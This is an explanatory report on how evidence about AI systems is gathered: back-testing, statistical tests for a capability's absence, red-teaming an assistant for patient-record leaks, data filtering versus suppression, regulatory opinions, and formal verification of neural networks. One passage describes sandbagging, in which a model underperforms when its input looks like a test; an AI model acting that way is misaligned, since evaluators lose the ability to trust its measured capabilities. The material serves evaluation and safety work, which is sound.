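A plan for future changes commits the maker to a test before anyone knows the result, but the maker runs the test itself. The FDA authorises the method beforehand and does not intend another review of the changes made under it. An auditor should therefore ask for both the plan and the test report for the version now installed. The approach also works only if the maker can list the changes in advance. This is feasible for an alarm, but much harder if a hospital's supplier replaces one general-purpose language model with another.

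### Back-testing a credit model

Back-testing, one form of the outcomes analysis in SR 26-2, checks a model's past predictions against the results. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 loan applicants into three bands by their predicted chance of default, and the bank lends to the first two:

| Band | Applicants | Predicted default rate | Loans made | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
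| A | 4,000 | 1% | 4,000 | 40 | 44 |
| B | 3,000 | 4% | 3,000 | 120 | 150 |
| C | 3,000 | 15% | 0 | – | Unknown |

Overall, 194 borrowers defaulted, compared with a prediction of 160. Chance could explain the difference in band A. In band B, an excess of 30 defaults would occur less than 1 percent of the time if the model were right and borrowers defaulted independently. But defaults are often linked, since a factory closure can put many people out of work at once, so the bank should look for such a cause before it rebuilds the model.

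The back-test provides no information about band C, so it can't support a decision to start lending to those applicants. If only 5 percent of them would have defaulted, the bank turned away 2,850 people who would have repaid. If 30 percent would have defaulted, the model badly underestimated the risk. The figures for bands A and B would be the same either way.

One remedy is to lend to a random sample of the people the model would reject. With 200 such loans and a true default rate of 15 percent, the bank would have to accept about 30 expected defaults to estimate the rate to within roughly five percentage points. The bank could also find out how rejected applicants repaid other lenders, but this covers only those another lender accepted, who are probably safer than the rest.

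Fraud models have a similar problem. A bank can ask the customer whether a blocked payment was genuine, but it usually treats a payment it lets through as genuine unless someone complains. It can therefore miss fraud when customers never check their statements.

A bank can also test a model on data from a period not used to train it, which the Federal Reserve calls "out-of-time testing". The test must use only information that was available when the bank made each decision. If a borrower's file includes a debt collector's letter from six months after the loan, the test will overstate the model's accuracy. The first sepsis model had a similar weakness, since it used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and doctors often order them because they already suspect an infection.

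### Watching for distribution shift

Outcomes such as loan defaults can take months to appear, so a monitoring team also watches for earlier signs of distribution shift. It can compare incoming cases with those in the original test, for example by checking whether the share of children's orders at the hospital has risen from 5 to 15 percent. It can also watch the model's outputs. Suppose an eye-screening program normally refers 20 of every 100 patients, but refers 35 of 100 one month. Chance alone would produce a number that high less than once in 1,000 months. The team still has to find out whether the patients, the camera or the software changed.

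A change in how common a disease is can make a system less useful even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the IDx-DR trial, 24 percent of patients had more than mild disease, and 73 percent of the patients the program flagged had it. In a clinic where only 10 percent of patients have it, the same program would be right about only 48 percent of those it flagged.

Some shifts don't change these figures. If doctors start using a new drug that alters how a disease looks, the number of referrals may stay the same while the program refers the wrong people. To detect this, the team must pay experts to provide correct answers for a sample of recent cases.

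US rules on monitoring AI devices after sale are still developing. Congress has asked the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to do this monitoring, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices, including how to monitor them in use (FDA, 2026).

### Gaps in field records

The hospital's assistant drafts about 730,000 orders a year. If a year passed without a seriously wrong dose, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit on the error rate of about one in 240,000 for the hospital's usual mix of orders. But if only 50 of those orders were for a particular cancer drug in children, the limit for those orders would be about 6 percent. Field records grow fastest for common cases and contain no data on emergencies that have not yet happened.

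That calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed and recorded each failure. A pharmacist who corrects a wrong dose during a busy shift may not report it. If reports fall from 30 one year to 15 the next, the assistant may have improved, or staff may have tired of reporting errors. The FDA suggests that makers consider how they will track misdiagnoses that do not meet its definition of an adverse event.

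In ordinary use, a clinic sends patients flagged for eye disease to a specialist and sends the others home, so it learns how many referrals were correct but not how many cases the program missed. The trial could count the 25 missed patients because experts graded everyone's images. A clinic could estimate the number of missed cases by having experts grade images from a random sample of patients the program had cleared. At the trial's rate, 500 such patients would include about 20 with the disease.

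Field records also cover only what people have asked a system to do. This matters little for IDx-DR, which can report only disease, no disease or a poor image, but a language model can respond to almost any request. If the hospital connects the assistant to a new database after six months of use, the existing logs contain no examples of what it can do with that access.

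## Tests that look for a capability and do not find it

The hospital's logs cover only requests that people have already made, so the supplier hires testers to try others. The testers pose as patients and visitors and try to get the assistant to reveal another person's record. They make 520 attempts over two weeks, and all of them fail. How much this result helps answer question C depends on what the testers tried and whether the same attempts would have worked against a model that does leak records.

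*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful attempt to elicit a capability as a lower bound on what the model can do. Failed attempts do not by themselves set an upper bound, because someone with more skill, more time or better tools might succeed.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides a capability test into four steps. The tester chooses a measure of the harm, builds a proxy task that resembles the harmful one or contains easier parts of it, gets the best possible performance from the model, and extrapolates from the result to real use. The proxy task often differs greatly from the harmful one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that testers cannot watch an amateur build a biological weapon with a model's help. They can instead check whether the model helps with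 a multiple-choice test on part of the process. A model might fail this proxy task and still be useful to the amateur, or pass it and not be useful.

### Absence as a hypothesis

Most statistical tests start from the assumption that there is no effect and look for evidence against it. Finding none does not prove the assumption, as Bilinski and Hatfield (2018) stress in *Seeking evidence of absence*. A tester who makes three half-hearted attempts will nearly always fail to refute the claim that the model lacks a capability.

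Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, turn the test round. The tester first sets a threshold, p<sub>0</sub>, for the success rate that would matter, and starts from the assumption that the model's rate is at least that high. Suppose n independent attempts produce k successes. The tester may conclude that the rate is below the threshold only if a model exactly at the threshold would rarely do so badly:

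P(k or fewer successes in n attempts, at rate p<sub>0</sub>) ≤ 0.05

When k is zero, this is the same as the zero-failure bound. A threshold of 1 percent then requires 299 attempts without a success, so a test of 100 attempts cannot establish absence at that threshold, even if every attempt fails.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The tests had too little chance of supporting the conclusion, even if it was true. This does not show that the models had the capabilities.

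They also propose a sequential test, in which the tester checks the evidence after every attempt and stops when it is strong enough. Suppose the tester wants to tell a rate of 1 percent from a rate of 0.1 percent. The tester keeps a running ratio that starts at 1 and measures how much better the lower rate explains the results:

- A failed attempt has a probability of 99.9 percent at the lower rate and 99 percent at the higher one, so it multiplies the ratio by about 1.009.
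- A success is ten times less likely at the lower rate, so it divides the ratio by ten.
- The tester concludes that the rate is below 1 percent if the ratio reaches 20, and gives up on that conclusion if it falls to one-twentieth.

In the sequential test, a model that never succeeds passes after 332 attempts. One success adds 255 attempts, and a model that succeeds twice in the first 179 fails. The test takes about 420 attempts on average for a model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent. A fixed test with similar error rates needs 628 attempts and allows up to two successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40 percent when the capability is truly absent.

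The limit of 20 already allows for checking after every attempt, so a model with a rate of 1 percent or more has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching it. By contrast, the hospital that extended its planned test after seeing an error gave a bad assistant an extra chance to pass.

Testers usually look for several capabilities at once, which raises the chance of missing at least one. If a model has ten capabilities, each exactly at the threshold, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a miss, the chance that at least one test misses is 40 percent. Bonferroni's correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use, would lower each test's allowed chance of a miss to 0.5 percent, which raises the minimum number of attempts per test from 299 to 528.

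*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends lenient corrections for studies of uplift, meaning how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. These studies usually start from the assumption that there is no uplift, so a strict correction makes a real danger easier to miss. When a study instead starts from the assumption that the capability is present, a strict correction makes it less likely that the study will wrongly rule the capability out.

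Uplift studies need human participants, and many have been too small. Suppose 3 of 10 people succeed with the model and 1 of 10 without it. The difference is far from statistically significant, and a developer might report "no significant uplift". But a rough 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.4 to 24, so the model might cut the success rate by more than half or raise it more than twentyfold. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety, for example a fivefold one. If the result is not significant, they ask for an equivalence test, which supports a claim of safety only if the data rule out effects beyond limits set in advance.

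### What 520 clean prompts are worth

The hypothesis test gives the auditor a yes or a no. Kaur instead measures how far a result should change the auditor's mind, using the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means that the result is equally likely either way and is no evidence at all. For n clean prompts, with an unsafe harm rate p<sub>u</sub> and an acceptable one p<sub>s</sub>, the ratio is

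[(1 − p<sub>u</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>s</sub>)]<sup>n</sup>

Suppose one model responds harmfully to 0.1 percent of prompts and another to 0.05 percent. In a test of 520 prompts, the worse model would give no harmful responses 59 percent of the time and the better one 77 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Zero harmful responses is therefore the most likely result for both models. An auditor who initially considered the two rates equally likely should still assign a 44 percent probability to the higher rate after seeing that result.

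| Harm rates compared | Probability of the worse rate after 520 clean prompts | Probability after one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

In the first row, finding no failures is strong evidence in the model's favour. Even one failure counts in its favour there, because a model with a harm rate of 1 percent would fail about five times on average. In the last row, finding no failures provides almost no evidence, and one failure is much more informative. For 520 prompts, the two results are equally informative when the worse rate is about 0.13 percent. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and asks developers to work out before testing which harm rates their test can address.

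The size of the test should also depend on how bad each kind of wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the unsafe and acceptable failure rates are equally likely. Kaur's rule then requires a result that cuts the odds of the unsafe rate by a factor of 100. If the unsafe rate is 1 percent and the acceptable rate is 0.5 percent, 915 prompts without a failure are enough. If the rates are 0.01 and 0.005 percent, the regulator needs about 92,000.

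These figures assume independent prompts, but benchmark writers often produce many variants of one template. If each template has 25 variants with a correlation of 0.1 between them, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

All this concerns how often a model does harm. Taken literally, question C is whether the model *can* reveal a record under any prompt. For that question, Kaur puts the likelihood ratio of a clean benchmark of any size at about 1.

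### A better search instead of a longer one

Adding prompts is an inefficient way to strengthen a null result. Kaur's formula also works for a skilled team that adapts its approach as it learns, if the auditor counts a whole campaign as one trial. For example, a hundred messages from an expert, each based on the last reply, count as one trial.

When a test campaign finds no harm, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the campaign was to find harm in an unsafe model and how likely it was to report harm in an acceptable one. The second probability is not always close to zero. For example, an assistant may invent a convincing patient record, and a tester who doesn't check it against the hospital's files will report a leak.

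If a testing campaign reports harm in 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, one campaign that finds no harm cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to do the same, if unsafe models respond harmfully to 0.1 percent of prompts and safe ones to 0.05 percent. If the campaign's rates are instead 90 and 85 percent, it reports harm in almost every model, and five campaigns that find none lower the odds by less than the single campaign in the first case. Kaur therefore considers the attack success rate, which developers often publish, a poor measure of a test's quality.

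To learn the first rate, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the capability. The hospital's supplier could train a copy of its model on the records of invented patients until it had memorised them, then give it to the testers without telling them which model it was. Suppose they extract an invented record in 9 campaigns out of 10. Failure on the real model would then be evidence that it lacks the capability, but weaker evidence than the 90 percent suggests, because ten campaigns are a small sample and the true rate could be as low as about 60 percent. At that rate, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model has the capability by a factor of only about 2.3.

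Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Anthropic has made a different comparison, between an automated attacker it built and the outsiders it pays through a bug bounty to find ways past its safeguards. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company aimed to match or exceed everyone in the bounty, compared the attacker's findings with those from bounties on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026, and recorded the goal as met in October. This is useful evidence about the strength of the search, although the attacker and the outsiders may have missed the same weakness.

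### Problems that more attempts do not solve

Repeating a poor test method 10,000 times gives a very precise estimate of how often that method works. For example, testers who only type questions into an assistant's chat window learn nothing about how it responds to an instruction hidden in a document it reads. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study the general problem of drawing conclusions about a family of tasks from a subset. They show that when a claim has to hold in several environments, the number of tests needed depends on how much those environments differ.

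The usual benchmarks seem to cover a narrow range of prompts. Kaur compared the prompts in two of them with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This narrowness matters less if the benchmark prompts resemble what attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

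People also improve models after the test by connecting new tools or writing programs that break a task into steps and feed them to the model one at a time. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore requires a large margin of safety for any argument that a model is incapable of something. A model has such a margin if it fails even easy versions of a harmful task. If it narrowly fails the hard version, it may succeed after the next improvement to the software around it. *Safety Cases* rates these arguments as weak in the long run, since more capable models will have some of the dangerous capabilities.

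A model may also underperform when its input looks like a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Extra prompts help little. If the model follows one policy throughout the test, every answer reflects that policy, and Kaur argues that the total evidence cannot exceed what the policy itself reveals. A positive control doesn't solve the problem, because the control may not sandbag. In the limitations of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic says its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

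Finally, someone may train the model further. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change, but it also applies when a hospital's supplier adapts a general model to clinical work.

### Suppressed knowledge and knowledge never learned

A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's answers by training the finished model to suppress it, or by removing it from the training text beforehand. An ordinary test may not distinguish the two methods. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared them by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The knowledge was biology related to biological weapons but harmless enough to appear in a public set of multiple-choice questions.

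For the filtered models, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, 8 to 9 percent of the total. The gentler one sent the flagged documents from the last phase of training to a small classifier, which kept about half of them. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

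The suppression method was circuit breaking, which gives a trained model further training so that harmful text disrupts its internal activity while other text affects it as before.

It was difficult to measure what a model didn't know, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second test in which the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

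| Challenge | Suppressed after training | Filtered beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Slightly better on multiple choice | Slightly better when rating answers separately |
| Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text | Protection soon disappears | No change |
| Further training on the removed subject | Much less resistant | Substantial resistance for 10,000 steps |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Model often fails to use it | Model uses it |
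| Further training plus the passage | Fails | Fails |

The second row should worry anyone who relies on suppression, because people needed no dangerous material to remove the protection. A hospital could remove it by accident while adapting a model to its own documents. One possible explanation, from earlier research quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, is that later training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a capability and leaves the capability in place.

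Filtering supports a much stronger claim of incapability, but part of the evidence is still that attacks failed to bring out the capability. The longest attack used about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, and took around 17 hours on two high-end chips. That was more than in any earlier study the researchers compared, but a serious attacker could easily do as much and continue for weeks. The models were also small and not especially good. These experiments cannot rule out that a much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that was not filtered out.

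Combining the two methods gave the best results overall, but no combination withstood further training and a helpful passage used together. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in the fourth row for models that stay on a provider's servers, because the provider could keep the sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users.

The hospital could similarly filter patient records out of the training data, so that the model has no stored records to leak. But the assistant has to read a patient's record in its prompt before it can draft an order, and filtering the training data does not protect that copy.

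### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that the model was unable to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the safeguards. It later explained that rising test scores meant it "could no longer confidently rule out" such help.

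Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time, the company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, met this condition. It was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 did, and under the policy, uncertainty was a reason for more protection even without proof that the model was dangerous.

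The new measures included classifiers that block harmful prompts and answers, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. They are meant to prevent extended help with a weapon, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic accepted a moderate increase in computation and some wrongly blocked questions.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December. For models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the company commits to maintaining or improving the 2025 protections. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds, it commits to protections at least as strong over a wider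 range of uses, and to sharing the most worrying routes with policymakers.

The policy now relies less on test thresholds. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends instead that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for the first kind of weapon but does not guarantee it, and the whole policy is voluntary. The change fairly reflects how little a null result can prove. The new standard is also harder for an outsider to enforce, because two reviewers can agree that a classifier is running and still disagree about whether an argument is strong. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic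 went further on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### Opinion 28/2024 and question C

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting their data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both "insignificant". Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to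 use to obtain the data.

This standard is stricter than a rate claim about ordinary use, because it includes attackers and protects each person separately, but weaker than a claim of incapability, because it allows a very small likelihood and excludes unreasonable efforts. The Board gives no figure for "insignificant". If a supplier trained a model on data from 100,000 patients and each had a one in 10,000 chance of exposure, about ten patients would lose their privacy. An authority might well object, even though the risk to each person looks tiny.

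How the opinion bears on question C depends on where the data could come from:

- **The supplier trained the model on none of the hospital's records.** The model then has no hospital record to reveal from memory, although public text may mention some of the same people. The best evidence is a reliable account of the training data.
- **The supplier trained the model on the hospital's records.** The opinion applies in full, and the 520 failed attempts cover only part of it. They went through the chat window, whereas the Board also wants authorities to consider direct access to the model. A filter on the assistant's answers would not stop someone who had the weights.
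- **The assistant has a patient's record in its prompt.** Data protection law covers this use whether or not the model is anonymous, and a finding of anonymity would not show that one patient's record stays out of another's conversation.

In the second case, the supplier would have to show more than a test that found nothing. The Board warns that successful tests against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It also expects authorities to look at four things, none of which is conclusive by itself: how the developer chose and filtered the data, whether it used privacy-preserving methods such as differential privacy, which attacks it tried, and who carried out the tests.

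Unlike the rest of that list, differential privacy doesn't depend on a search. The developer adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the result much. In its basic form, any given outcome of training is at most e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely with a person's record as without it, or about 2.7 times if ε is 1. This limits every attack on the trained model, including attacks nobody has invented, though most practical versions allow a very small probability of exceeding the limit.

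The limit applies to whatever the developer counts as one record. If each clinical note is one record and a patient has ten notes, the factor for the patient can reach e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. A programming error can also break the guarantee, so auditors still test for leaks. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) uses sequential testing because the number of trials needed depends on the size of the leak, which the auditor does not know beforehand.

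The Board also accepts that authorities may require different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can access. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) state that anonymity may vary from one organisation to another. Under this approach, the same model might be anonymous for a clinic that sees only its answers, but personal data for the supplier that holds the weights and the original records. The final guidelines would replace the 2014 guidance on which the opinion partly relies, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026).

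If an authority cannot confirm that the supplier took effective measures, it may find that the supplier has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even without extracting a record. If the supplier loses the claim of anonymity, the model itself comes under data protection law, but it is not banned. A supplier with only 520 failed extraction attempts as evidence would probably do better not to claim anonymity, and to guard the weights as carefully as the patient records.

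## Mathematical proof about a neural network

The supplier's 520 failed attempts left almost every possible prompt untried. A mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs, even an infinite one, because it works from the network's weights instead of a sample of its answers. Researchers have taken such proofs furthest in aviation, where the networks are small and dangerous situations can be defined numerically.

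### A proof by hand

Consider a network with one input, x, which can be any number between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units, and each applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. The first unit computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The property to prove is that y is never more than 1. The simplest method is to track the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can take:

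- x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
- −x also lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1.
- The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

These interval bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. They allow both units to reach 1 at the same input, although the first reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

Splitting the problem by the sign of x solves this:

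- If x is zero or more, the first unit gives x and the second gives 0. Then y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is zero or less, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives −x. Then y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Every allowed x falls under one of the two cases, so the property holds for all of them.

The split works because a ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. Once the prover fixes the state of every unit, the network reduces to a linear formula whose maximum is easy to find. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so 20 units can give about a million cases and 300 units can give roughly 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

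### How solvers avoid most of the cases

Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, which meets it at both ends, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the prover adds the two lines, the x terms cancel and leave 1, so the property follows without splitting into cases. This technique is a form of bound propagation, and it improves on plain intervals because it tracks how both units depend on the same x.

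In larger networks even these bounds are often too loose. Solvers then combine them with splitting, in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. The solver computes bounds on the output for the whole input range. If the bounds satisfy the property, the proof is finished.
2. If they do not, the solver looks for an actual violation. An input that breaks the property is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it.
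3. If the solver finds neither, it splits the problem in two, either by assuming that one unit is on or off or by halving the range of one input. It then returns to step 1 for each half.

Each assumption also tightens the bounds on other units, often enough to show that a unit is always on or always off within that branch, so the solver never has to split on it. If the solver reaches its time limit before closing every branch, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

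### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had calculated the best advice for each situation and stored the results in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft computers. They trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. But a network can give advice that was never in the table. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out bad advice in situations that were not simulated.

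*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver for this problem. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units in six layers. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

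Reluplex begins with trial values that may break some of the network's rules, for example by giving a unit a negative input and a positive output. It repairs these values one at a time and splits on a unit only after repeated repairs to it have failed. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the units settled the state of all the others.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
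|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
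| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved three more properties of single networks, and the slowest proof took 50 hours. On eight easier questions about two of the networks, the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three within four hours, while Reluplex answered all eight, each in at most about a minute and a half.

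The violation of the last property listed exposed a real disagreement between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. The 35 violations of the second property turned out to be acceptable because the property the researchers had written was itself wrong. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to recommend a turn even when the intruder is far away.

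These proofs cover only the advice. They do not show that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move and whether the sensors are right. Katz and colleagues also point out that their solver used rounded arithmetic. They took precautions against rounding errors, but those precautions did not strictly guarantee the results.

### The 2026 verification competition

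Solvers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on 3,373 checks in the main track, using rented computers of equal cost. Eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

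The ACAS Xu properties are now among the easier tests. Three tools settled all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the five that Reluplex had left unfinished. They proved the property in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, took less than three seconds on most checks. Like the other leading tools, it runs on graphics processors and combines bound propagation with branch and bound.

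This speed matters because a proof applies to only one set of weights. If a supplier retrains an ACAS Xu network, the old proofs no longer apply, but repeating all of them would take minutes.

The winner's results on other networks were more mixed:

| Network | Number of weights | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Electricity grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
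| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Object recognition in small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The grid networks predict how to run power stations at the lowest cost for a given demand. The checks test whether small changes in demand could make a prediction break the limits on power lines, generators or voltage by more than a set tolerance. A grid operator could use a proof that this cannot happen as evidence about the network, although the changes in demand do not exactly follow physical laws.

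Each image check determines whether any change up to a certain size could alter the network's answer for one photograph. The result for VGG-16 therefore covers only small changes to 18 chosen photographs and does not extend to others. Some of the checks allowed only one pixel to change.

A network's operations, as well as its size, can make a proof difficult. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have far fewer weights than VGG-16 but contain operations that are harder to bound. The benchmark's designers had already simplified them to two or three layers. A language model with seven billion weights is about 100,000 times larger than these transformers.

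Developers can make proofs easier by training a network for that purpose, but this lowers its accuracy. One such network in the competition classified 83.5 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly. For 66 percent, a solver could also prove that the answer stayed correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A version trained to withstand 8 steps classified 57 percent of the photographs correctly and was provably robust on 35 percent.

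### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main track. One tool new to the competition gave 955 such answers, which its developer traced largely to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The winning tool gave one, on a set of checks that includes deliberately hidden counterexamples.

The competition probably missed some errors. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks on the vision transformers, while the winner reported 123. The designers of those checks had already removed nearly all the cases for which they could find a counterexample, so the other tools had little chance of contradicting ACT. ACT may be a large advance, but its ten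 wrong answers elsewhere are a reason for caution.

Rounding also causes disputes. Many solvers model the network with exact numbers, but a computer running it rounds at every step, and two computers may round differently. If an output is extremely close to the limit, the same input can violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, made no known errors. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. An auditor may not want to rely on a verifier, whether an AI system or a graduate student wrote it. A good solution would be for each verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal. Until then, an auditor can ask for the same result from two unrelated tools.

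Some published certificates for language models need even more care. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds how two older models, BERT-tiny and GPT-2, respond to tiny changes in their input. The researchers multiply an estimate by a safety factor to get each bound. With a factor of 1.5, some bounds were wrong. A factor of 2 produced no wrong bounds on 150 sample texts, but it reduced the share of texts with a certificate from 54 to 40 percent at the main size of change. The safety factor is therefore justified by testing, and by the zero-failure formula, 150 samples without a wrong bound still allow about 2 percent of texts to have one.

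### Safety Nets

A different approach accepts that the network will make mistakes and stores the corrections. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, applied it to two simplified open-source relatives of the ACAS family, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. The table of correct advice serves as the specification, and the developer builds the system in three steps:

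1. The developer trains small networks to reproduce the table.
2. A program runs the networks on every entry in the table and records each one they get wrong.
3. The correct advice for those entries goes into a second, much smaller table, the safety net. In flight, the system looks there first and uses a network only if it finds nothing.

The combined system matches the original table on every entry. The program checks every entry, so no solver is necessary. Exhaustive testing of this kind is the exception to Dijkstra's rule that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence.

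| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the original table | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Entries in the safety net | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the combined system | 5 megabytes | 223 megabytes |

A full table would need at least four gigabytes of memory, but a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes. A worse network would be just as safe but would need a larger safety net.

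The guarantee covers only the points in the table. A real aircraft is nearly always between points, so the system rounds its position, angle and speed to the nearest entry. The turning table has 41 values for the direction of the intruder. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and the system may act on a direction that is off by up to 4.5 degrees. The original table-based system reduced this problem by averaging between neighbouring entries. A 2021 version of Safety Nets avoided it by dividing the space into 304,000 small boxes and using verification tools, including Reluplex, to try to prove that the network's advice was right throughout each box. Boxes without a proof went into the safety net.

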